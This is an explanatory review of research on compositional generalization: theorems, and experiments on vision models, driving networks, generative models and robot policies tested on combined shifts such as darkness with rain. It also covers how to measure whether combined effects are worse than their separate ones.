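Several theorems guarantee that a model will generalize to unseen combinations. All of them restrict how the factors can combine, so that the conditions in the training data determine the unseen ones.

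Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, assume that each factor produces its own component, and that a composition function C combines the components into an image:

f(z₁, z₂) = C(φ₁(z₁), φ₂(z₂))

In their experiments, z₁ and z₂ describe two simple figures, φ₁ and φ₂ draw each figure separately, and C lays one drawing over the other. The theorem states that a model is correct on every combination if:

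- The model has the same form and uses the correct C.
- The training data contain every value of each factor that occurs in testing, though not every combination.
- The training images vary enough to reveal each component in full. If one figure always hides part of the other, no model can learn what the hidden part looks like.
- The functions are smooth enough, and the true and learned components agree at one starting point.
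- The model fits the training data perfectly.

The proof starts with a small change in z₁ while z₂ stays fixed. The resulting change in the image depends on C and on how φ₁ changes with z₁. Since C is known, the change in φ₁ can be calculated. Adding up these changes from the starting point gives φ₁ for every value of z₁ in the training data, and the same procedure gives φ₂. C then determines the image for every combination of these z₁ and z₂ values.

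Wiedemer and colleagues tested this with training images in which one figure could vary while the other stayed almost fixed, much as in single-factor training. They scored each model by R², where 1 is a perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average image. A general network scored 0.95 on images like those it had trained on, but −0.50 over all combinations. A network with the correct composition function scored 0.96 on the first test and 0.95 on the second. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since another version of the network did not meet the third and still generalized.

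*Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) studies models that must also learn what the factors are. It requires the image to be a sum of parts, f(z₁, z₂) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂), and the model to have the same form. The mixed second derivative of this sum is zero, so the effect of changing z₁ does not depend on z₂. This is the equivalent of w3 = 0 for smooth functions.

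The proof compares the mixed derivatives of the true and learned functions. If the parts are sufficiently nonlinear, these derivatives can match only when each learned part depends on only one true factor. Each learned part then equals a true part plus a constant, and the constants cancel in the sum, so the model can recombine the parts correctly. In one experiment, two balls moved up and down, and no training image showed both in the upper half. The additive model could still generate images with both balls high, but a model without the additive restriction could not.

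The theorem extends to effects that multiply, since a logarithm turns products into sums. It does not cover effects that are simply present or absent, because the factors must vary continuously and the training data must cover an area of possible values. Even when severity varies continuously, training on each effect alone covers only two lines, one for darkness without rain and one for rain without darkness. To cover an area, the training data would need at least some images with slight rain at different levels of darkness.

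Mahajan and colleagues deal with effects that are present or absent, and they allow many different images for each condition. They give every value of every attribute an energy, which is a score that is low for images that match that value. The probability of an image falls exponentially as the sum of these energies rises. Taking logarithms turns the probabilities back into sums, so the distribution of rainy-night images follows from the other three, up to a constant that makes the probabilities total 1:

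p(image | dark, rain) ∝ p(image | dark) · p(image | rain) / p(image | clean)

The formula gives the dark and rainy conditions a weight of +1 each and the clean condition a weight of −1. The theorem covers any condition whose attributes are a weighted sum of those in training, with weights that add up to 1. Mahajan and colleagues prove that generalization beyond this set, the "discrete affine hull", is impossible without further assumptions. Without clean images, the weights for a rainy night would add up to 2, and the condition would fall outside the set. With them, the set includes every combination of any number of effects. For darkness, rain and fog together, the formula adds the three single-effect conditions and subtracts the clean condition twice. Under this assumption, 7 conditions would be enough to determine all 64.

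Mahajan and colleagues' method needs labels for the attributes in the training data, but it worked fairly well on real photographs. They trained classifiers on pictures of water birds and land birds in front of water or land, leaving out one of the four groups each time. Group DRO, an existing method that gives more weight to the groups with the highest error, reached 87.3% accuracy on its worst group when all four groups were in training and only 42.3% on average when one was missing. Group DRO cannot give more weight to a group with no images. With Mahajan and colleagues' method, worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 78.7%.

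### Whether darkness and rain meet the assumptions

| Assumption | Darkness with rain |
|---|---|
| Training contains every value of each effect | Can hold if daytime rain in the data is as varied as rain at night |
| Neither effect changes the other's component | Fails, because lamps and exposure time change how drops look |
| The model has the correct rule for combining effects | Holds only roughly, because simple equations leave out wet-road reflections and light scattered by lens drops |
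| The effects add, directly or after a known transformation | Holds at best in parts of the image |
| Different scenes give different images | Fails in practice when noise hides a pedestrian |
| The model fits the training data perfectly | Holds only approximately |

Rain streaks near a headlamp stay about as bright as by day, so the changes from darkness and rain roughly add there. Far from any lamp, the changes multiply, so they add only after taking logarithms. Adding the changes, with or without logarithms, therefore doesn't work for a whole night photograph.

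The rule for probabilities also gives a wrong prediction for the worked example. If the noise follows a bell curve, the rule predicts an average road brightness of 0.20 on a rainy night, the same as adding the separate changes. The actual value was 0.296, higher by almost five standard deviations of the noise. If darkness and rain each more than doubled the variance of the clean image, the rule would give a negative variance, which is impossible.

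Training can provably determine the unseen combinations even when the effects interact in some ways. Brady and colleagues describe a larger class of functions, which adds polynomial terms such as c·z₁·z₂ to the separate parts, and call it the largest class for which anyone has proved this. The result doesn't help when each training image shows only one effect, because z₁·z₂ is then zero in every image and the images can't determine c.

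A detector also has a harder task than the models in the theorems of Wiedemer and Lachapelle. Those models turn factors into images, and engineers can build an additive rule into them. A detector has to work backwards from images to factors. Brady and colleagues show that the corresponding restriction on a model that works backwards depends on the geometry of all possible images, including those missing from training, so engineers generally can't build it in explicitly.

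Their experiments with computer-rendered animals suggest that this matters most when factors affect the same pixels. Networks they trained from scratch scored almost 100% on familiar combinations. The networks scored 96% to 99.9% on new combinations of two animals that never overlapped, 53% to 65% on new combinations of animal and texture, and less than 8% on new combinations of animal and background. Large-scale pretraining improved the results for textures and backgrounds. Darkness and rain also affect the same pixels, but these experiments tested neither, and most commercial detectors probably start from pretrained networks.

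Recent theoretical papers look for the simple rule in the network's internal description of an image instead. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) considers networks in which this description is a sum of one vector per factor. The description of a rainy night would then equal the dry-night description plus the rainy-day description minus the dry-day description, even if the pixels don't add this way. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) presents a condition on the internal description and the training data as both necessary and sufficient for any network, even when the composition function is unknown. An engineer would still need rainy-night images to check whether a particular detector's internal descriptions of them meet the requirements.

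### Small errors on each effect and large errors on both

The assumptions hold only approximately, and Wiedemer and colleagues do not establish how much error to expect as a result. Their guarantee requires a perfect fit, and they leave bounds for imperfect models to future work.

Suppose the small model has no interaction term and its error is at most ε in each of the three training conditions. Its output for a rainy night is its output for darkness plus its output for rain minus its output for the clean image, so these errors can add up to 3ε. If the true interaction has size I, the total error is at most 3ε + I. For a combination of six effects, the bound is 11ε + I, where I includes the interactions among all six. In the contrast example, I is 0.048, so even with ε = 0 the error is larger than the true contrast of 0.028.

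If the model itself can contain an interaction between darkness and rain, and nothing limits the size of that interaction, then its errors on each condition alone put no bound on its error when they occur together. For example, a detector could make no errors in darkness alone or in rain alone, yet report no pedestrians whenever an image is both dark and rainy.

A detector that misses 5% of pedestrians in darkness and 5% in rain can miss more than 10% on rainy nights. The probability that at least one of two events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, but that rule doesn't apply here because darkness and rain together can cause a miss that neither would cause alone. If every pedestrian were like the one in the worked example, the detector would miss none of them in darkness, none in rain and all of them on rainy nights.

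An estimate of the interaction therefore has to come from knowledge of the physics or from images that contain both effects. Mild combinations, such as drizzle at dusk, can provide some evidence, but extrapolating from them to full strength magnifies small measurement errors. Suppose d and r can take any value from 0 to 1, the formula for f still holds, and the first three weights are correct. At d = r = 0.2, the product d·r is only 0.04, so an error of 0.001 in the contrast measured there becomes an error of 0.025 at d = r = 1, almost as large as the true contrast at that point.

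## Experiments that train on single effects and test on combinations

Training on single effects does not determine how a model will behave on combinations, so the only way to find out what a particular network does is to test it on them. Standard benchmarks are little help. *TESTNAV* (2026), which proposes a way to search for combinations that break a model, notes that ImageNet-C "cannot capture interactions between co-occurring corruptions".

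The experiment by Mason and colleagues almost exactly matches the definition of single-factor training. They trained image classifiers on six corruptions, never more than one per image, and tested them on images with two to six at once.

### Six corruptions and 160 combinations

The six corruptions are a change of contrast, blur, impulse noise (random pixels replaced by other values), inversion into a photographic negative, rotation by 90 degrees, and a swirl that twists the image around its centre. Mason and colleagues applied each one to every training image at one fixed severity and also kept the clean images, which gave seven training conditions.

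The test includes all 57 combinations that six effects allow. Many of them appear in several versions, because applying the same corruptions in a different order can give a different image:

| Corruptions in the image | Different sets | Possible ordered sequences | Sequences tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 20 | 120 | 40 |
| 4 | 15 | 360 | 30 |
| 5 | 6 | 720 | 30 |
| 6 | 1 | 720 | 30 |

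Testing every sequence would have required 1,950 conditions, most of them with five or six corruptions. Mason and colleagues sampled 160, partly to save computing time and partly so that the largest combinations would not dominate the results.

They repeated the experiment on three datasets, with a different network for each. EMNIST contains handwritten characters in 47 classes, CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of ten kinds of object, and FaceScrub contains the faces of 388 people. Random guessing would be right about 2% of the time on EMNIST, 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.3% on FaceScrub, so accuracy above chance can still be very low, especially for faces.

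Mason and colleagues chose settings such as the learning rate using held-back images from the seven training conditions, so they did not use the combinations for tuning either. An engineer without any rainy-night images would have to tune the model the same way.

### Above chance but below the ceiling

Ordinary training minimizes the average classification error over all seven conditions. The resulting networks were nearly as accurate on each corruption alone as a network trained and tested on clean images. They scored far above chance on pairs of corruptions and still did relatively well with three. Accuracy kept falling as more corruptions were combined, and it was rarely above chance with five or six.

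The networks did better on pairs than one might expect from the argument about undetermined weights. Their training error did not measure performance on pairs, yet much of what they had learned about single corruptions carried over. Ordinary training still fell short of the ceiling on every pair.

Some of that shortfall must come from the images, because blur and noise destroy detail. Mason and colleagues did not train a reference network on the combinations, so for most pairs we can't tell how much of the loss was avoidable. Pairs of corruptions that can be undone exactly are more informative. Inverting an image replaces each pixel value v with 255 − v, and rotating it only moves the pixels, so a rotated negative keeps all the information in the original. The networks fell short of the ceiling on these pairs too, and lost detail can't be the reason.

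A jointly trained network might also have performed slightly worse, since it would have had more conditions to handle. That drop was probably small, because the same networks handled seven conditions at once with almost no drop in performance. Most of the gap on invertible pairs therefore seems to be a failure to generalize.

The scores for five and six corruptions are much harder to interpret. A small photograph that has been blurred, swirled, rotated, inverted, reduced in contrast and covered with noise may contain too little information for any network to classify it, so chance-level accuracy on such images is only weak evidence about generalization.

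Mason and colleagues loosely compare their corruptions to weather, with noise standing for rain on a windscreen, blur for fog and contrast for changes in brightness. The comparison is limited because they deliberately avoided effects whose order changes what is physically happening in the scene. Their example is blurring and shrinking an image. An image that is blurred and then shrunk shows a distant blurry object, while one that is shrunk and then blurred shows a distant sharp object seen by someone with poor eyesight.

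They avoided pairs like darkness and rain, where the order in which the effects are applied changes how brightly the drops are lit. Their combinations also consist only of the six known operations applied in sequence, whereas a rainy night has effects that neither darkness nor rain produces alone. If networks fall short on a rotated negative image, there is little reason to expect them to do better on a rainy night, but the size of the shortfall could be quite different.

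### Training a network to ignore corruptions

A common proposal for improving generalization is to make a network's internal description of an image invariant, meaning that it stays the same whether the image is clean, blurred or noisy. A classifier using this description could ignore the corruption. Proponents hope the description will also stay the same under corruptions, or combinations of them, that were missing from training.

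Mason and colleagues tested this with contrastive training. Each batch contains the same images in all seven conditions. The training procedure pulls together the descriptions of different versions of the same image and pushes apart the descriptions of different images. For each pair of versions it minimizes

ℓ = −log [ exp(s₊/τ) / Σ exp(s₋/τ) ]

Here s₊ is the similarity, from −1 to 1, between two versions of one image. The sum runs over the similarities s₋ between one of these versions and the versions of every other image in the batch. The constant τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. Mason and colleagues set it to 0.15, so raising s₊ from 0.3 to 0.9 multiplies the numerator by about 55. The network minimizes this loss together with the ordinary classification error, so it can't satisfy the requirement by giving every image the same description.

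In this experiment, contrastive training gave only slightly higher accuracy on combinations than ordinary training, even though it had the advantage of an exact clean counterpart for each corrupted image. The largest improvement was on CIFAR-10.

To find out why, Mason and colleagues measured invariance in individual neurons in the layer just before the output. They took the class of image to which a neuron responds most strongly and compared its average activation under different corruptions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. They give this example of a single neuron:

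| Image | Activation |
|---|---|
| Clean | 1.000 |
| Contrast change | 0.998 |
| Blur | 0.955 |
| Contrast change and blur | 0.638 |

The elemental invariance score is 1 minus the largest difference between the activations in the training conditions, here 1 − (1.000 − 0.955) = 0.955. The composition invariance score is 1 minus the difference between the activation on the combination and the closest training activation, here 1 − (0.955 − 0.638) = 0.683. This neuron responds almost identically to clean, low-contrast and blurred images, but its response drops by about a third when an image is both low-contrast and blurred. A network's score is the median over its neurons.

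On EMNIST, accuracy on combinations had a strong positive correlation with the composition score but no meaningful correlation with the elemental score. The correlation with the composition score is unsurprising, because a network that responds to a combination much as it does to a single corruption should classify both about equally well. The two scores were only weakly related to each other, and in some cases negatively, so networks with greater invariance across single corruptions were not reliably more invariant on combinations.

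The formula for f in the previous section shows how this can happen. Suppose a neuron's activation is w0 + w1·d + w2·r + w3·d·r, where d stands for darkness and r for rain. Contrastive training can push w1 and w2 to zero, which makes the activation identical on dry days, dry nights and rainy days. The elemental score is then a perfect 1. On a rainy night the activation is w0 + w3, and the training still leaves w3 undetermined because d·r is 0 in all three training conditions.

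CIFAR-10 was an exception. With ordinary training, networks there were more accurate on combinations whose single corruptions produced similar activations. Contrastive training made the activations slightly more similar, but accuracy no longer correlated with similarity. Mason and colleagues do not explain these results, which make it hard to defend a general rule that similar activations go with either higher or lower accuracy.

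The experiment also does not clearly rule out that much stronger invariance might improve accuracy on combinations. Contrastive training raised the elemental scores only slightly, possibly because the settings that worked best on the training conditions gave the contrastive loss a small weight. On EMNIST, however, the modular network described below had lower elemental scores but was more accurate on some combinations than either of the other approaches was on any.

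### A separate module for each corruption

The modular network builds the structure of the problem into the architecture. Instead of training all the weights on all the corruptions, Mason and colleagues gave each corruption its own module, a small group of extra layers that tries to undo it inside the network. They built the system in four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on clean images, then freeze its weights.
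2. For each corruption, train a module briefly at every possible position between the network's layers. Keep the position with the best accuracy on held-back images with that corruption.
3. Finish training the module there, so that its output for a corrupted image is close to what the frozen network computes for the clean version.
4. To classify an image with several corruptions, insert the modules for all of them.

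A rainy-night version would use one module for darkness and another for rain, and neither would need training images of rainy nights. The rain module would still have to work on input that differs from its training data, which includes rain only in daylight.

In the main results, the modular network had a higher average accuracy on combinations than ordinary or contrastive training in every comparison except pairs of corruptions on FaceScrub, where contrastive training did marginally better. The paper concludes that modularity helps more than invariance, but three features of the method limit what an engineer can conclude from this result.

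The modular network requires a list of the corruptions in each test image, while the other networks receive only the pixels. Part of its advantage could therefore come from this extra information, and the experiment includes no ordinary network that also receives it. A car would have to detect darkness and rain from its sensors before choosing the right modules, and any detection mistake would reduce the benefit.

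Training the modules also requires pairs of images, one clean and one corrupted. Software can easily produce these for blur or rotation, but a photograph taken in real rain rarely has an exact dry counterpart. Contrastive training as Mason and colleagues set it up also needs such pairs, while ordinary training doesn't.

The results varied a great deal between runs. Mason and colleagues trained everything with three random seeds, which set the random choices made during training, and chose one seed for the main results because it was the most instructive. With another seed, the modular network did better on CIFAR-10 images with five corruptions but substantially worse on FaceScrub. The abstract's claim that the modular approach is "consistently" better is therefore slightly overstated.

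Most of this variation came from where the modules were placed. Moving a module might hardly change accuracy on the single corruption it was trained for, but could greatly change accuracy on combinations. This is an example of the problem in the previous section, and the selection in step 2 cannot identify which position will work best on combinations.

Module order is a further difficulty. To undo two operations exactly, the last one has to be undone first, but the modular network generally applies its modules in the order of their positions, whatever order the corruptions came in. If the order of two corruptions matters, one sequence of modules can't be ideal for both orders.

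Mason and colleagues also tried undoing the corruptions in the image itself before classifying it, using a chain of networks that each remove one corruption. The chain did relatively poorly on two or three corruptions, largely because it was sensitive to order, but it often did better than every other method on more corruptions, so no approach was best throughout.

Separate components can also make a network much larger. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models* (2025) reports results from more than 5,000 vision models, trained and then tested on new combinations of familiar concepts, though not of weather and light. Networks that keep attributes fully separate had a parameter overhead of 600%. The paper's own design, Attribute Invariant Networks, had an overhead of 16% and improved accuracy by 23.43% over the baselines. Built-in structure may therefore help without a complete set of extra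 layers for every effect.

### Steering with nine changes at once

A 2021 driving study offers a less controlled but more practical test. Researchers trained networks to predict the steering angle from a camera image and altered the training images in nine ways: blur, noise, lens distortion, and shifts in red, green, blue, hue, saturation and brightness. The training data apparently contained these changes one at a time, alongside clean images. The test included six random combinations, each with all nine changes at different strengths.

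The comparison network had trained only on clean images. The scores are mean accuracies in per cent, and the last two rows are for effects that were missing from both networks' training data:

| Test images | Clean training | Training with single changes |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest blur | 73.3 | 88.6 |
| Strongest noise | 73.2 | 79.4 |
| Strongest distortion | 49.2 | 83.3 |
| Second-strongest darkening | 53.2 | 89.5 |
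| Average of the six combinations | 52.5 | 74.6 |
| Strongest snow | 55.3 | 76.7 |
| Strongest fog | 48.1 | 56.1 |

Training on single changes raised average accuracy on the combinations by 22 points. After this training, the network's lowest accuracy on any single change in its training data was 76.4%, and it scored below that on four of the six combinations. Accuracy ranged from 65.3% to 86.2% across the combinations even though each contained the same nine changes, so the strengths of the changes must matter as well as their number.

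Accuracy in the strongest snow rose by 21 points, even though the network never trained on snow. Training on varied images seems to have made the network more robust in general, which could also account for much of the 22-point gain on combinations. It is therefore less certain that the network recombined what it had learned about each change. The experiment also lacks a network trained on the combinations themselves, so it can't show how much of the remaining loss better training would recover.

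The benefit was smaller for object detection. When the researchers used the same method to train YOLOv4, a widely used detector, its mAP on combined changes rose by an average of about 5 points. This may be partly because steering depends mainly on large features such as the direction of the road, while a detector also has to find small objects. However, changes in mAP and steering accuracy are not directly comparable.

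### Generating turns by day and by night

*What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (Farid, Sahay and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models that generate images can produce combinations missing from their training data. Generating an image from given factors is a different task from recognizing objects in an image, but the experiments are useful here because they vary one design choice at a time while keeping the training images the same.

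In the simplest experiment, the images show shapes that vary in form, colour and size. The models train on big red circles and on images that differ from them in one respect: big red triangles, big blue circles and small red circles. This matches single-factor training with three effects, where the big red circle is the clean condition. The hardest test uses small blue triangles, which combine all three changes.

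Farid and colleagues mainly compared two kinds of model. DiT produces continuous numbers, which a decoder turns into an image. MaskGIT chooses from a fixed list of image fragments, much as a language model chooses words. Separate classifiers checked whether each generated image had the requested form, colour and size. The table gives the percentage of images with all three correct:

| Model and form of request | Combinations in training | Two changes | Three changes |
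|---|---|---|---|
| DiT, exact values | 97.3 | 99.0 | 96.9 |
| DiT, text | 74.2 | 71.4 | 48.4 |
| DiT, text with some factors left out in training | 76.6 | 62.5 | 1.6 |
| MaskGIT, exact values | 85.6 | 52.4 | 0.7 |

DiT and MaskGIT were trained on the same four kinds of image. With exact values, DiT did as well on new combinations as on familiar ones, while MaskGIT almost never produced a correct small blue triangle. When Farid and colleagues changed MaskGIT to produce a continuous output instead of choosing from a fixed list, its performance on new combinations improved sharply, so they identify the type of output as a main cause of the difference.

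Incomplete descriptions could hurt performance nearly as much. When the text sometimes left out a factor during training, DiT's score on three changes fell from 48.4% to 1.6%. Its score on familiar combinations rose slightly, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the problem. When descriptions were incomplete, DiT often replaced a new combination with a similar one from training, such as a big red triangle instead of a big blue one.

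Farid and colleagues then used real driving video from Tokyo, with time of day and direction of travel as the two factors. They held out right turns by day and left turns at night, and trained on the other four combinations: left turns by day, right turns at night, and driving straight ahead at either time. Each model received seven frames of a real clip and generated the next 30. The models received no labels for time of day or direction, so they had to infer both from those seven frames.

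To judge the results, Farid and colleagues searched 600 real clips, 100 for each combination, for the one most similar to each generated clip. The match counted as correct if it had the intended combination. Adding up the matches for each factor separately also shows which factor the models got wrong:

| Intended clip | Model | Both correct | Time of day correct | Direction correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
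| Right turn by day | DiT version | 47% | 85% | 53% |
| Right turn by day | MaskGIT version | 18% | 82% | 29% |
| Left turn at night | DiT version | 43% | 81% | 56% |
| Left turn at night | MaskGIT version | 14% | 80% | 29% |
| | Chance | 17% | 50% | 33% |

The two versions preserved the time of day about equally well and differed almost entirely in how well they preserved the direction of the turn. In the training data, daytime turns always went left and nighttime turns always went right. The MaskGIT version often followed this pattern even when the opening frames showed the opposite, and 56% of its clips for left turns at night most closely resembled right turns at night. Leaving out the other combinations had created a correlation between time of day and direction, which the model had apparently learned.

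A detector could pick up a similar correlation from single-factor training. If rain in the training data always appears in daylight, the detector can learn to treat a bright sky as part of what rain looks like. This would cause no errors in training, but the detector might fail to recognize rain at night.

The DiT version was also unreliable, with fewer than half its clips matching the intended combination. Farid and colleagues do not report how often clips of familiar combinations match correctly, so some of these errors may come from the matching method. A separate measure, the Fréchet video distance, is lower when generated clips are more like real ones. For the DiT version, it rose from 730 on familiar combinations to 2,258 on new ones, a considerable drop in quality. For the MaskGIT version, it rose from 2,321 to 3,198, so the DiT version's clips of new combinations were about as close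 to real video as the MaskGIT version's clips of familiar ones.

The video is real, but the held-out combinations pair light with a manoeuvre, not with weather. A left turn looks much the same at night as by day, apart from the light. The label "night" also covers tunnels, where the light is low but it never rains. The clips therefore do not test whether a model can change how it represents one factor when the other changes, as rain at night would require.

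## When combined effects are worse than the sum of their parts

In the experiments above, models usually scored lower on combinations than on single effects, as expected when each added effect does some damage of its own. A more informative test is whether the score is lower than the single effects would predict. The interaction is the observed score minus the predicted one. The same results can give a negative, zero or positive interaction, depending on the rule used to predict the score.

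### Five predictions from the same scores

Suppose a classifier labels 90% of images correctly on dry days, 60% in darkness, 50% in rain and 30% when it is dark and raining. Five simple rules give five different predictions for the last score:

| Rule | Calculation | Prediction | Interaction, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the point losses | 90 − 30 − 40 | 20% | +10 |
| Multiply the ratios to the clean score | 90 × 60/90 × 50/90 | 33% | −3 |
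| Add the changes in log-odds | odds of 9 / (6 × 9) | 14% | +16 |
| Multiply the success rates | 0.60 × 0.50 | 30% | 0 |
| Take the lower single score | the smaller of 60 and 50 | 50% | −20 |

The log-odds rule adds up the changes that darkness and rain each make to the logarithm of the odds, which is the same as dividing the odds by one factor for each condition. The odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one, which is 9 on dry days, 1.5 in darkness and 1 in rain. Darkness therefore divides the odds by 6 and rain divides them by 9. Together they would divide the odds by 54, leaving one right answer for every six wrong ones, or 14% accuracy.

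The right rule depends on how the effects cause errors. Adding the points lost suits effects that make the model fail on different images, while multiplying suits effects that cause failures independently of each other. The log-odds rule suits a model with an internal score that each effect lowers by a fixed amount. The lower single-effect score is the right prediction if the milder effect causes failures only on images where the harsher one does too.

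The prediction can also depend on whether we count right or wrong answers. In the example, darkness multiplies the error rate by 4 and rain multiplies it by 5, so the ratio rule applied to errors predicts an error rate of 200%. Adding changes in percentage points or log-odds gives the same prediction either way.

No rule is correct for every model, so a claim that two effects are "worse than the sum of their parts" means little unless its author names the rule. Choosing the rule before looking at the results is also safer. Tang and colleagues found that simulated darkness and snow do not add in the pixels, but this doesn't settle the choice, because a model's accuracy could still follow any of these rules.

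### Failures that only the combination causes

Adding the point losses can reveal that some images fail only when darkness and rain combine, whichever model of the combined effect is right. Suppose there are 100 test images and neither effect ever turns a wrong answer into a right one. The classifier labels 90 images correctly on dry days. Darkness makes it fail on 30 of these, and rain makes it fail on 40. If the failures are on 70 different images, 20 remain correct. If the 30 are all among the 40, 50 remain correct. Any combined score from 20% to 50% is therefore possible even if no image fails only in the combination. A score below 20% would prove that such images exist, but the observed 30% does not show whether they do.

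To tell whether combined effects are worse than the sum of their parts, researchers have to compare results image by image. Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, made this kind of comparison for six robot policies, which are models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They varied the camera position, the lighting, the robot's starting pose, the image quality, the precision of the movements and the wording of the instruction. At each of three severities, every policy attempted the same 400 task set-ups under each change alone and then under all six at once.

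The interaction is the success rate under all the changes at once, minus the rate predicted by multiplying the success rates under each change alone. It has two parts. The first is the share of set-ups that succeed under every change separately, minus the predicted rate. This measures how much the separate changes cause the same set-ups to fail. The second is the success rate under all the changes at once, minus the share of set-ups that succeed under every change separately. Measuring it requires testing the changes together.

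In the classifier example, the product gives a predicted score of 30%, and the observed score is also 30%. Suppose the model correctly classifies 45 of the 100 images both in darkness alone and in rain alone. The first part of the interaction is then 45 − 30 = +15 points, and the second part is 30 − 45 = −15 points. The total interaction is zero, yet the model fails on at least 15 images only when it is both dark and raining.

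The overall effect of combining changes can hide opposite outcomes in individual set-ups. Sawada and Kasahara distinguish "emergent failures", where a policy succeeds under every change alone but fails under all of them together, from "compensated successes", where it fails under at least one change alone but succeeds under all of them together. Even where the two nearly cancelled out and left no statistically detectable difference, as many as 29.0% of set-ups changed outcome in one of these ways. The largest share in any condition was 34.5%. For one policy, VLA-JEPA, 75% of the failures under all six mild changes together occurred in set-ups where it had succeeded under each change alone.

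Some policies act partly at random, so the outcome of a set-up could also change by chance. When Sawada and Kasahara repeated the tests of those policies, the rates of both kinds of change varied by only a few percentage points. This is only partly reassuring, because random failures would also recur at a steady rate.

### Near the floor and near the ceiling

Accuracy cannot fall below zero, and on multiple-choice questions it seldom falls far below chance. Because of this floor effect, a second shift can remove little accuracy once the first has removed most of it, and the combined loss looks smaller than the sum of the separate losses.

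In *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), another test of robot policies, one change related to how movements are executed was enough to reduce nine of 17 policies to a 0.0% success rate, including one that succeeded 97.1% of the time in normal conditions. Adding a second change could not lower the success rate of those nine any further, however harmful that change might be on its own.

The opposite happens near the top of the scale. A model with plenty of accuracy to spare may lose little under either effect and a lot under both. Suppose that each effect divides the odds of a correct answer by 7.4 and that the effects combine exactly as the log-odds rule predicts:

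| Test images | Clean | One effect | Both effects | Addition predicts | Interaction by addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% | 88% | 50% | 78% | −28 points |
| Hard | 73% | 27% | 5% | −19% | +24 points |

Both rows contain the same two effects, but their combination is much worse than the sum of its parts on easy images and much better on hard ones. An engineer who measured the interaction only by adding the points lost to each effect could mistake the difficulty of the test set for a property of darkness and rain.

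Comparing a combined loss with the sum of separate losses can be difficult when scores are already low. He et al. report that simulated rain lowered the scores of 23 open models on questions about driving videos by an average of 8.9 points, and simulated night lowered them by 6.4. Adding these gives a predicted loss of 15.3 points for rain at night, a combination they did not test. They warn that harder questions, on which clean accuracy is already lower, may leave less room for a further decline. *ToolRobustBench* (2026), which tests language models that operate software tools, leaves out combinations with scores close to zero. Most of the remaining combinations were harder than their parts. A few appeared easier, and the paper names floor effects as one possible reason.

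### Two corruptions that each cause failure

A ceiling on the failure rate explains a result that at first looks like strong evidence that combined corruptions do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. In *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?*, Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues (2026) tested two robot policies, OpenVLA and π0.5, on ten simulated tasks with six corruptions: changed lighting, a changed table, a changed viewpoint, an added object, blur and fog. They tested each corruption alone, all 15 pairs and two sets of three, with 100 attempts per corrupted condition and 200 in clean conditions.

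The aim was to find out which corruption is worth fixing when several are present. Sobolewski and colleagues define the benefit of removing a corruption as the fall in the probability of failure:

benefit = risk with the corruption − risk without it, with everything else unchanged

Directly measuring the benefit of removing a corruption means running the policy with and without it. A separately trained model instead estimates the risk from a single camera image and the instruction. Its internal description of the image has one part for the scene and one part for each corruption. To estimate the benefit of removing fog, for example, the model sets the fog part to zero and calculates the risk again.

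For OpenVLA with changed lighting and viewpoint, removing the lighting change lowered the estimated risk by only 0.04, and removing the viewpoint change lowered it by 0.19. Removing both lowered it by 0.86, close to the measured value of 0.85. These estimates also imply how much harm each corruption does when added to clean images. If removing both saves 0.86 and removing the viewpoint change saves 0.19, the lighting change alone must account for the remaining 0.67:

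| Change in failure risk | Lighting | Viewpoint | Sum | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise when added to clean images | 0.67 | 0.82 | 1.49 | 0.86 |
| Fall when removed from the pair | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.86 |

Together, the two shifts do less harm than the sum of their separate harms, but fixing both helps more than the sum of the gains from fixing each alone. Both differences are 0.63 because they measure the same interaction, one starting from conditions with neither shift and the other from conditions with both.

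OpenVLA failed in 85% of attempts when only the lighting changed and in 96% when only the viewpoint changed. Either change is usually enough to cause failure, and an attempt that fails for both reasons still counts as one failure, so the harms overlap. For the same reason, correcting only the lighting would leave most attempts failing because of the viewpoint.

Removing one effect at a time can mislead anyone diagnosing a failure. An engineer who restored the lighting would see a gain of about 4 percentage points and might conclude that lighting hardly mattered, even though darkening the clean images raises the risk of failure by about 67 points.

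The policy π0.5, by contrast, was sensitive mainly to blur, and its pairs of corruptions were mostly additive. When only one corruption in a pair does much harm, the sum of the two harms is almost the same as the larger one, so the pair can easily be additive. The added object had little effect on OpenVLA, and pairs that contained it showed no compounding either. Additivity here probably depends more on which corruptions each policy tolerates than on any general law about how corruptions combine.

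The figures are approximate. The risk model's average error on combinations was 0.101 for OpenVLA, so its estimate of 0.04 is hard to distinguish from zero. The measured values come from a test set of roughly 20 attempts per corrupted condition. The main contrast holds despite these limitations, because 0.86 is far larger than 0.23. But the risk model was trained on examples of the pairs as well as on single corruptions, so its accuracy is not evidence that interactions can be predicted from single effects.

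On a real robot arm controlled by a version of π0.5, near-darkness alone raised the risk of failure by 0.96, so a second effect could have added at most 0.04. Fog alone raised the risk by 0.56. Adding the two effects predicts an increase of 1.52, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1.

### When the hardest shift dominates

In a much larger comparison of single and concurrent shifts, Jeon and colleagues tested 26 algorithms on 168 pairs of training and test datasets, training more than 100,000 models in total. Concurrent shifts lowered accuracy more than single shifts on average, and three at once were harder than two. However, when one shift was much harder than the others, adding the others tended to make little difference.

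The paper combines three kinds of shift. In one of its datasets, the task is to name a coloured shape on a coloured background:

- With a spurious correlation, almost all squares in training are red, almost all ellipses yellow and almost all hearts blue. In testing, every shape appears equally often in every colour.
- With low data drift, some values are rare in training. There may be only a few red shapes, for example.
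- With an unseen data shift, some values are absent from training, such as purple backgrounds.

Spurious correlation was the hardest kind of shift. Adding either of the other two caused almost no further drop in performance, and spurious correlation alone was harder than the other two combined.

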